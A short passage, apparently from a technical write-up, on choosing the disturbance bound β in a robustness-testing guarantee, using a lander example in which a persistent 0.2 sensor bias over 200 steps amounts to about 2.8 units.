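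β is hard to choose. Cherenson and colleagues say it can be a tuning parameter when its true value is unknown, but the guarantee then depends on the tester's guess. Persistent errors also require a large β. Adding a constant 0.2 to one of the lander's readings for 200 steps moves the disturbance sequence by 0.2 × √200, or about 2.8 units. If a tester considered only a single reading and set β to 0.2, the guarantee wouldn't cover this small bias.
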